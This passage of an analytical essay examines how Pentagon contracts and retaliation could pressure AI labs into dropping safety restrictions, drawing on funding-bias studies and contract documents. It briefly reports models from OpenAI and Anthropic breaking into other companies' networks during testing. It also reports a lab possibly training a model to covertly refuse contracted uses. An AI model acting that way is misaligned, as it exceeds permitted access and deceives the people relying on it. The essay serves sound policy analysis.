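An open demand is the easiest kind of influence to see. The customer asks the lab to drop a restriction and names a penalty for refusing, and the lab's managers decide whether keeping the restriction is worth the penalty. Nienhüser reports Pfeffer and Salancik's point that a "meek" organisation invites more demands, because others judge their chances by whether earlier demands succeeded. A lab that gives up its limit on surveillance gives officials some reason to expect that it will also give up its limit on autonomous weapons.

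Organisations can also pretend to comply with a demand, for example by choosing the measure of success themselves. A lab might accept every lawful use in its contract but train its model to refuse some of them, which is roughly what government lawyers feared Anthropic would do. It could instead mislead the public by keeping a red line in its published policy while signing a contract with exceptions that make the line meaningless.

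A lab can censor itself without the customer asking it to. Suppose that shortly before a lab bids for a military contract, its researchers find that its model often misidentifies vehicles in drone footage. A manager who fears embarrassing the customer might delay a paper on the errors or publish it with milder wording. The government might never learn of this, though it might have preferred to know about the errors.

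Managers can also come to believe what is convenient. Emerson described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. The weaker party remains just as dependent, so the next demand is just as hard to resist. A manager who drops a restriction to win a contract may later decide that the restriction was naive. That judgment may be correct, but even the manager may not be able to tell.

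Labs know that their safety positions can hurt them politically. Anthropic warned investors that its stance could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Its prospectus mentioned the government's attitudes as well as its actions as a risk to revenue, Business Standard reported. If customers avoid a company that officials merely dislike, officials can hurt it without issuing an order that a court could review. Anthropic nevertheless had no plans to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Less defiant labs might keep silent for fear of punishment, which an analyst in Roytburg's article called a "chilling effect".

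A government customer may also gain influence as the lab hires people to serve it. Pfeffer and Salancik held that the units best able to handle an organisation's critical problems gain power within it. A lab that sells to the military needs salespeople who know its purchasing rules, engineers with security clearances and lawyers who can negotiate with it. These people understand the customer better than anyone else at the lab, so managers will ask them what a new restriction would cost. They also have an interest in the answer, because their jobs depend on the contracts. Even if everyone acts in good faith, managers can end up hearing more about the cost of a restriction than about its benefits.

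A large customer could influence a lab's decisions by affecting whom it appoints to make them. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that powerful outsiders affect an organisation largely through its choice of executives, and that people in power tend to choose others like themselves. Davis and Cobb note that companies reliant on government contracts may invite former senators and cabinet members onto their boards. Anthropic's board includes Chris Liddell, who was a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. Such a director could help a company stand up to the government or reach a settlement with it, and his or her career history is not enough to tell which. Board appointments may also matter less than these examples suggest, since Davis and Cobb report that by the 1990s large firms rarely shared directors with their major buyers or suppliers.

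Staff departures can affect a lab's decisions more slowly. If people who object to military work leave and people comfortable with it replace them, the lab's average opinion shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. After a few years, there may be nobody left at the lab who would defend a restriction on that work.

### A simple model of retaliation

Suppose a lab must decide whether to keep a restriction that its government customer dislikes. Let V be what the restriction is worth to the lab, including the harm it prevents and the trust it earns. Keeping it costs the lab the contract, which brings a yearly profit of g. The customer may also retaliate, with probability q, and cause a wider loss of L. The lab keeps the restriction if

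V > g + qL

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contract would earn a lab a profit of g = $0.1 billion, that the lab would lose L = $3 billion if the customer retaliated against it for keeping a safety restriction, and that the chance of retaliation is q = 0.3. The expected loss from retaliation is then 0.3 × $3 billion = $0.9 billion, nine times the profit from the contract, and the lab keeps the restriction only if it is worth more than the combined $1 billion. Even if the chance of retaliation were only 4 per cent, the expected loss would exceed the profit. Looking only at the contract would therefore badly understate the pressure on the lab.

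The value of g is generous, because Anthropic's Pentagon agreement averages at most $100 million a year in revenue, before costs. The value of L is also large. At PitchBook's estimated gross margin of 44 per cent, Anthropic would have to lose nearly $7 billion in sales, or about 15 per cent of its yearly revenue at the 2026 rate, to lose $3 billion in profit. Retaliation on this scale would have to drive away many customers with no military business.

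A lab's decision changes when a rival will accept the customer's terms. The customer can then punish the lab and still get a good model, so its threat is more believable. And if the rival supplies the same capability for the same use, the lab's refusal no longer prevents the harm.

To see how these effects combine, suppose the restriction is worth $1.2 billion to the lab. Of this, $0.7 billion comes from preventing a harmful use and $0.5 billion from keeping the trust of staff and other customers. Suppose also that the chance of retaliation is 0.1 without a rival and 0.3 with one.

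| Case | Value of the restriction | Cost of keeping it | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No willing rival | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | Keeps it |
| Rival makes the threat more believable | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | Keeps it |
| Rival makes refusal useless against the harm | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Keeps it |
| Rival does both | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | Drops it |

With these numbers, neither effect alone would change the lab's choice, but the two together would. The lab may therefore give up a restriction it would have kept if its rivals had kept theirs. Several labs could all prefer that none of them allow a certain use, yet all allow it because each expects another to do so.

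In early 2026, xAI seemed to be such a rival. Axios' source identified it as the lab that had told the Pentagon it was "ok with 'all lawful use'" at every classification level.

The model leaves out later disputes. If giving in invites further demands, the expected harm from those demands is another reason to keep the restriction. The government may also find it worthwhile to punish one lab even if it loses more than the dispute is worth, because other labs will see the punishment, which raises q for them. Someone involved in the dispute acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the Pentagon's talks with its three rivals.

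The model also assumes that managers can put a dollar value on not helping with mass surveillance. Some would say that they can't or shouldn't, and a lab that treats a restriction as absolute has in effect set V above any loss the customer is likely to threaten. Anthropic used absolute terms when it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The model still describes the losses that the company's managers, staff and shareholders would bear if it took such a stance.

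### What helps a lab to resist

Military buyers want models that work, so the Pentagon has good reason to pay for research that makes them more reliable. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the labs do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain situations, or why. Axios gave the example of an autonomous weapon that can destroy a swarm of dangerous drones almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight.

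Military customers share labs' interest in reliable models, so their demand is a reason to expect more testing and engineering. But it gives little protection to a lab's limits on use. A perfectly reliable model could still be used to sort through the private messages of millions of people. Making the model more reliable does not address an objection to that use, and may make the model more attractive to the customer.

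A lab can also gain revenue by being trusted. Schneier and Sanders argued that branding matters a lot when models perform about equally well, and that Anthropic's public stand may be worth the lost contracts. This is plausible, because if the stand raised Anthropic's revenue by just 1 per cent at its 2026 rate, the company would gain about $440 million a year, over four times what the Pentagon would pay in an average year if it spent up to the contract's full ceiling. But some customers may see a company in conflict with its own government as a risky supplier. Trust also gives a lab a commercial reason to keep a restriction only if customers notice and like it.

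Researchers and engineers can discourage a lab from making concessions because they may leave if it does. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal fight, and Axios reported that labs may fear similar revolts. A lab with few people who can train a frontier model cannot easily replace them. This protection is weaker if all the other labs have accepted the same terms, because staff who object would have no better lab to move to. It also weakens if models do more and more of the work, as Anthropic says is happening in its own research.

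### Whether Anthropic's trustees could resist a threat to the firm

Anthropic has built a defence into its governance. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not think this was enough, because the legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

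The company designed this arrangement mainly for conflicts between profit and the public good. The trustees have no financial stake, so they don't lose money if a decision lowers the share price.

If a threat endangers the whole firm, a trustee who cares only about making AI safe may still want Anthropic to survive, because a ruined company could do no safety research and would leave the frontier to labs the trustee trusts less. In the model, owning no shares removes the trustee's personal part of L but not the damage to the company's mission. Protecting the mission could be a better reason to give in than protecting one's own wealth, and so harder to resist. A trustee could also conclude that giving in would itself defeat the mission, and having no financial stake doesn't determine which conclusion is right.

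The Trust has practical limits too. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. Replacing directors is a slow way to respond to an ultimatum that expires within days. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that, as of early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. The chief executive could break ties while it was vacant.

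*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a supermajority of stockholders could also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for stockholders. The required majority grows over time. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stressed this weakness. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which he thought looked like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The founders' power could help if they want to resist the government, but then they are protecting the company's independence and the Trust adds little.

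Amodei himself refused the Pentagon's terms for Anthropic in 2026, so the dispute did not test the Trust. A test would come if managers wanted to accept such terms and the trustees did not. The Trust's designers called it a "modest experiment", which still seems about right.

### Who should decide on military uses

Many people think a lab's independence should be limited in military matters. Voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them if they misuse the armed forces, but they have no such power over a lab's chief executive. In their view, a company that forbids a use the legislature has made legal is overriding a decision that belongs to the public.

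Secrecy and speed strengthen the Pentagon's case against letting a supplier limit how its products are used. Officers know things about an operation that they can't share with a supplier, and officials told Axios that it would be unworkable to argue over individual uses with Anthropic before or after the fact. Schneier and Sanders, who admired Amodei's stand but considered it mostly posturing, thought that the Pentagon could reasonably demand products that meet its needs. They noted that the tanks and artillery it buys do not come with ethical guard rails.

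The principle also has to apply to suppliers with worse motives. If a lab may prohibit surveillance because its founders value privacy, another could prohibit help for an ally because its owner dislikes that country. Anyone who welcomes the first restriction has to explain what would prevent the second. A military also wants to know how the software it depends on will behave in a crisis. Shazhaev argued that a lab could tighten a restriction and break a military workflow overnight. That overstates the danger for Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot alter after delivery, but it could happen with models that a lab runs in its own data centres and with future versions of Claude.

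Defenders of the labs reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding the army. The Pentagon can buy from a rival, use an open-weight model or pay to develop its own. A supplier may also know more than the buyer about whether its product is safe. This makes Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons easier to defend than its refusal to allow mass surveillance, because the case against such weapons depends partly on how reliable the model is. The objection to surveillance is mostly moral, and AI researchers have no special expertise in morality. But a supplier can decline a sale on moral grounds without having such expertise or claiming authority over what the buyer does.

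A defence secretary's demand also may not reflect what voters want. It is not a law, and Congress may never have considered whether AI should make lawful but laborious kinds of surveillance easy. Schneier and Sanders argued that if the public finds such uses unacceptable, it should pass new legal restrictions instead of relying on companies to refuse. Good laws would make the labs' own rules less important. Until they exist, a lab's refusal at least makes the disagreement public, although it doesn't prevent another supplier from agreeing.

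A lab's right to refuse a government customer is strongest when the government has other suppliers. If only one lab could provide a capability that the country urgently needed, its refusal would work much like a veto over policy, and the case for some legal power to compel it would be much stronger. Competition from rivals willing to supply the government makes it harder for a lab to keep a restriction, but it also makes the restriction less of a threat to democratic control.

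Both sides can accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a lab whose terms it dislikes. The Pentagon can also reasonably ask its contractors to keep that lab's model out of military systems, since the lab's restrictions would also apply to a contractor's product that used the model. Democratic authority over the armed forces is a weaker justification for retaliating against the lab's unrelated business, because a bank's use of Claude to answer customers' emails doesn't affect how the country fights.

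## What studies of other fields show about money and judgement

Resource dependence theory suggests how a government could influence a lab, but not how much. Researchers in other fields have measured the funding effect, which is the tendency of research or judgements to favour whoever pays for them. They found a large effect among pollution auditors in India, and smaller or disputed ones among accountants and drug companies. How much these findings apply to AI labs depends on who is judging what, since an auditor judges the client that pays it, while a lab judges its own product and then sells it.

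### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so it barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

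The safeguards achieved little. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them.

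Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random, assigned each one a random auditor, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of these auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

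The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these factories too. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93 per cent of the factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to pick one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

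Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms volunteering for it.

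The factories also polluted less once the regulator was getting accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the readings from a few very dirty factories under the old system are capped. Convinced by the results, the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

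This is strong evidence that people will misreport facts to keep a customer, even at the risk of losing their licence. It is weaker evidence about which remedy works, because the experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone checked, all at once. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay would have done much without the checks, since auditors could have pocketed the extra money. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not assigned it at random.

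The factories wanted false readings, but the Pentagon, as a buyer, has reason to want accurate ones. A lab that tests its own model is more like a factory that employs its own inspector, and it has that conflict of interest whoever the customer is, including banks and hospitals. The experiment applies most directly to outside firms that a lab chooses and pays to test its models.

The Gujarat audit study applies to government sales when a lab has to judge what the customer is doing. If a lab learns that an agency may be breaching its contract by using the model to watch Americans, it must decide whether to accuse a customer it wants to keep, and nobody will make a surprise visit to check its answer. The auditors in Gujarat at least had access to the factories, whereas Anthropic cannot read the prompts that the Pentagon sends to Claude Gov, so it could rarely report accurately even if it had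 every incentive to.

### Company accountants and credit raters

Accountants who check companies' books have the same conflict of interest, since the company pays them. By around 2000 many audit firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited, which raised the concern that an auditor might go easy on a client's accounts to protect the consulting business. American regulators then made companies disclose how much they paid their auditors for each kind of work, which allowed researchers to look for a connection between consulting fees and lenient audits.

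Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to beat profit forecasts by a small margin. These companies also had larger "discretionary accruals", which are adjustments to profit that rest on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Both can be signs that managers have massaged the accounts and that the auditor has let them. Higher fees for the audit itself went with fewer of these signs, so the type of fee seemed to matter as well as the amount. Investors may have been a little worried too, because companies that disclosed unexpectedly large non-audit fees tended to do worse than their peers on the stock market that day, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees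 on Accounting Practices*.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached the opposite conclusion in 2002. They studied whether auditors of financially distressed companies had issued a "going concern" opinion, a public warning that a company might not survive. They found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned from a company and the auditor's willingness to give the warning. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

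The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Accruals are the client's own figures, and outsiders can only estimate how much of them is discretionary. A company that is growing fast or reorganising may buy a lot of consulting and also have unusual accruals, even if nobody cheated. A going concern opinion is the auditor's own public decision, and investors may well sue the auditor if a company collapses without one. Both teams could therefore be right, if auditors yield to clients only on judgements that outsiders can't easily see. But neither team could assign fees at random, so differences between the companies might explain either result.

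Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, allow a closer comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the idea that judgements are affected by how much the judge stands to lose, as well as by who pays.

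If labs behave like accountants, a government customer will find it harder to change a lab's published red lines than its less visible judgements. Staff, journalists and rivals notice when a lab drops a ban on autonomous weapons, but few outsiders would notice if it described a risk as "moderate" instead of "serious", or counted an ambiguous test as a pass. The hope of follow-on contracts is also roughly equivalent to the consulting fees. But accountants can lose their professional licences and have a long history of being sued. AI labs face less of either risk, so the reassuring result about going concern opinions may not apply to them.

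### Drug companies' trials of their own products

Drug companies, like AI labs, test products that they hope to sell. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that the product worked and half reached a favourable conclusion, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67 per cent.

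The evidence on harmful side effects is much weaker. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms, but the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the real difference could go either way. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked, low for conclusions and very low for harms. This makes the review harder to apply to AI safety, because harms are the closest match.

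The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks miss whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable.

Company-funded trials may favour the sponsor's drug because companies pay for trials of drugs that really are better, or because they choose weak drugs for comparison. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided both problems by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives under different sponsors. For example, fourteen trials funded solely by Wyeth compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only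 one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer was the sponsor.

Most of that difference came from companies' decisions about what to publish. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials registered in advance. Other practices changed in the same years, so registration may not be the only cause. But it is a plausible remedy, because a company can't easily hide a trial it has already announced.

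Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 2,725 trials and found no significant link overall between commercial funding and how large a benefit the trials reported. The pooled studies that looked only at whether a company had paid found no effect, but those that looked at whether the company could influence the trial found that trials open to such influence exaggerated benefits by about 12 per cent. A larger project, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), gave a preliminary estimate that commercially funded trials in general exaggerated benefits by about 10 per cent.

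Control over the research may therefore matter more than money alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides some evidence for this. Among 409 prominent trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with shared funding. The comparison does not adjust for differences between the drugs, so it is only suggestive.

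In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that researchers should drop the idea of funding bias, because nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown convincingly that industry money produces systematic errors. Oostrom's work answers the objection about mechanism fairly well. Part of the disagreement may be over what "bias" means. If a company runs ten honest trials and publishes the six that went well, none of the six contains an error, but a doctor who reads them will still think too highly of the drug.

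An AI lab could mislead people in the same way. It decides which tests of its models to run and, unless a law or contract requires otherwise, which results to publish. Those choices would tend to favour its products even if it had no government customers, so the drug studies are mainly evidence about commercial pressure in general. They also suggest that readers who find no fault with a lab's published tests have learnt little about the unpublished ones. If labs announced their safety tests before running them, as drug researchers now do, outsiders could at least ask about any whose results were not published.

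Military sales could add to the problem through secrecy, because the Pentagon may want to see bad results itself but not mind if nobody else does. A lab could then report a model's faults honestly to the Pentagon and publish nothing. This would make the soldiers who use the model safer, but other customers, and researchers studying the same faults, would not learn of them.

### Military money and American physics

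The studies described so far are about whether money changes the answers people give. A funder can also change which questions they ask. Historians have debated whether this happened in American physics after the Second World War, when the armed forces became its main source of money.

In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the historian of science David Kaiser (2020) presented figures that his colleague Paul Forman had collected on American funding for basic research in physics. That funding grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96 per cent of it came from defence agencies, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. The government created a civilian funder, the National Science Foundation, in 1950, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 per cent.

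Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money had redirected American physics. In his view, physicists moved towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, while still believing that they chose their own problems. Physicists who wanted a laboratory learned which proposals got funded, without anyone having to falsify a result or obey an order.

Kevles gave a more favourable account of the same period in *Cold war and hot physics*. He wrote that physics flourished under its military patrons, both in fields close to weapons and electronics and in high-energy particle physics, and that the result was "a diversification of physics". Civilian scientists also influenced the government, gaining access to the White House through an advisory committee set up in 1951 and helping to speed up the missile programme.

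Forman and Kevles could both be largely right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of physics money before the war went to questions of no military interest, and that this share then fell to 40 per cent. With 25 times as much money in total, spending on those questions would still have grown more than twelvefold. That would fit both Forman's view that physics turned sharply towards military problems and Kevles's view that almost every part of it grew.

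A later article, *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), tested the argument on the fields that Forman's side had relied on most, including the physics behind lasers. It reports that the physicists' own papers show that those who built military devices were working on fundamental questions at the same time. This counts against the idea that work on devices crowded out deeper work, but it cannot show what the same people would have done with civilian money, because there was hardly any civilian money to compare. The funding figures cannot show this either, since they record only who paid for physics.

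The number of physicists is easier to measure than their choice of problems. According to Kaiser, the number of new physics doctorates each year grew about twice as fast after the war as the number across all fields, and later fell much more steeply. The population of the usual age for graduate study was shrinking during the growth, so he attributed it to deliberate government policies and incentives.

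AI labs get a much smaller share of their money from defence agencies than physics did, and a safety researcher at a lab doesn't have to apply to the armed forces for a grant. On the present figures, government money is far too small to redirect the labs' safety research in the way Forman described.

Government customers could still shift the research a little without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement includes forecasting how adversaries might misuse AI. This work is useful, but the researchers who do it have less time for other topics, such as how governments might misuse AI against their own citizens. If the Pentagon's purchases grew a hundredfold, a lab would probably hire more people for the first topic than for the second. All the research it published might be accurate, but it might know much more about some dangers than about others. It might also know more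 about every danger than it would have without the money, as physicists did.

### Who pays academic AI researchers

University researchers could in principle correct a lab that had convinced itself of a convenient view of its own model, but many of them also take money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology firms. They compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academics who studied smoking.

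The comparison is only partly fair. Tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on a danger they knew about, whereas technology firms have ordinary reasons to support computer science, such as finding people to hire. Abdalla and Abdalla counted who had received money, but did not show that recipients reached different conclusions from colleagues without it. Companies may also fund professors who already agree with them. The money would then change nobody's mind, but it would help those professors' work more than others'.

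In Gujarat the auditor depended on the factory, and in the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic the lab may depend on the government. But a professor with an industry grant may depend on the lab or one of its competitors. If a lab softened its account of a risk to please a government, some of the people best able to notice would have their own reasons not to criticise it. Other academics have no such ties, and professors with tenure can risk annoying a funder. But neither group can test a model that runs only on classified systems, so for military versions such as Claude Gov the main check on the lab's judgement is the government that bought the model.

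## What the contracts require of the labs

Outsiders cannot test the models that run on classified systems, but some of the contracts for those models are now public. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's agreements with AI labs. Under these agreements, the labs supply advice, training and forecasts as well as software. In 2026 the Pentagon also set out to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts. The clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the lab's usage policy prohibits it.

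### The documents and their gaps

The Intercept obtained the documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments to them. The government heavily redacted many of the documents, though The Intercept gave no figure for how much is missing. For example, the government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it removed the descriptions of items the Pentagon added to its purchases as the project grew.

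The documents also cover OpenAI more fully than its rivals. They include its contract for classified networks, while The Intercept was still waiting for the other labs' equivalent contracts. A term that appears only in OpenAI's documents may therefore also be in the other labs' unreleased contracts.

Even a complete contract shows only what each side owes the other. It may require the lab to give a briefing on a model's performance, but it doesn't show whether the lab's staff were frank about the model's faults.

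### Advice and joint exercises

All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. The labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models and brief it on how well they perform and how fast they are likely to improve. The labs also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they may receive data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future use of AI.

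Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four labs take part in tabletop exercises, where participants work through an imagined scenario.

This exchange could make the models safer. If a lab knows that analysts will use its model to sort reports from a war zone, it can test the model on similar reports and correct the errors it finds. But staff who learn about a fault through a classified briefing may be unable to publish what they know. The exchange also gives the labs some influence over their customer, since a lab that comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy can recommend the kind of work its own models do well.

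Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the labs say they have set. She pointed out that labs were still announcing red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to work on "autonomous systems" for the military. But that phrase also covers systems such as a supply drone that plans its own route, and helping to build one would not breach Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

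### Who should forecast the risks

The labs also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what dangers coming models may bring. According to the contracts, the Pentagon is buying these forecasts because labs are skilled at predicting such risks and have a clear view of the next wave of models, so they can help it "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. This reasoning is sensible, if limited, since a lab may know months before anyone else that its next model is much better at breaking into computer networks.

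Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says labs should not judge the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that doing so is a conflict of interest, and that leaving life-or-death judgements to the labs is a "subversion of democratic processes". She wants the public to rely on independent assessments. She thinks the labs' forecasts so far offer little evidence and emphasise risks that the labs benefit from discussing, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence.

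A lab that sells both a model and a forecast has reason to play down the model's faults. It also has reason to exaggerate what hostile countries will soon do with AI, because customers buy more when they are frightened. Both errors would encourage the Pentagon to buy, so they would not cancel out.

Khlaaf also doubts that the labs are fit to help build safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. That is a fair criticism of the labs' control over their models, but the labs disclosed the incidents themselves, which is some evidence that they can report bad news about their own products.

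Independent assessors would have less reason to distort their findings, but they would need the labs' permission to examine unreleased models. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably buy the labs' forecasts and pay someone else to check them. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone, and it is unclear from the contract terms The Intercept described whether it does.

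### The "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum from Hegseth. He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, interpreted this as rejecting all usage limits except statutory ones, and noted that the Pentagon had not yet published the clause. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the demand for "all lawful use" highly unusual.

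Suppose an agency buys phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to work out which Americans attended a series of protests, and the agency's lawyers consider this legal. The agency would probably be breaking its agreement under Anthropic's usage policy, but it would be within its rights under an "any lawful use" clause. The clause affects only uses that are legal but that the lab would otherwise prohibit, and the labs' red lines are largely about such uses.

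The clause also does not change the model itself, so a model trained to refuse requests like the one about protesters will still refuse them unless the lab retrains it. Other parts of the memorandum may affect how labs train and test their models. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He also wanted the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Objectivity and speed of deployment were both to be primary criteria for choosing suppliers, so a lab that took three months to test the military version of a new model might lose sales. Hegseth accepted this trade-off, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

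The case for the clause is practical as well as democratic. Without it, a military unit that uses models from four companies would have to follow four sets of rules. Under the clause, the limits come from laws that Congress can change and courts can interpret. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead AI negotiator, as saying that the department "always strictly complies" with the law and has comprehensive policies on human oversight of weapons.

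That protects people only as well as the law does. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, according to emails described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency can legally buy many of the records that phones and web browsers produce. Until recently, it would have needed many analysts to turn those records into files on millions of people, and the cost of those analysts limited surveillance that the law allowed.

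### OpenAI's amendment of February 2026

OpenAI amended its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 to let the military use its models on classified networks. Under the amended contract, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the system. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands that run American military operations.

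OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, presents these engineers as a safeguard. The company wrote that they would have security clearances and that its safety researchers would be "in the loop". The terms that The Intercept quoted concern helping the military use the system. The same engineer could do both jobs, but it would be awkward to report a commander's staff for misusing the system while also helping them use it.

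The contract may cover this further in a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. That section might let OpenAI block a use it considers dangerous, or it might let the Pentagon overrule OpenAI's filters. No such section appears in the documents released about Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI obtained better protection, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

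Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI told The Intercept that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking this explanation, but it is plausible, since negotiators often propose terms that the other side rejects. It also fits OpenAI's statement that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of filters and monitors it runs around a model. If the explanation is right, the drafts are evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a provision, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

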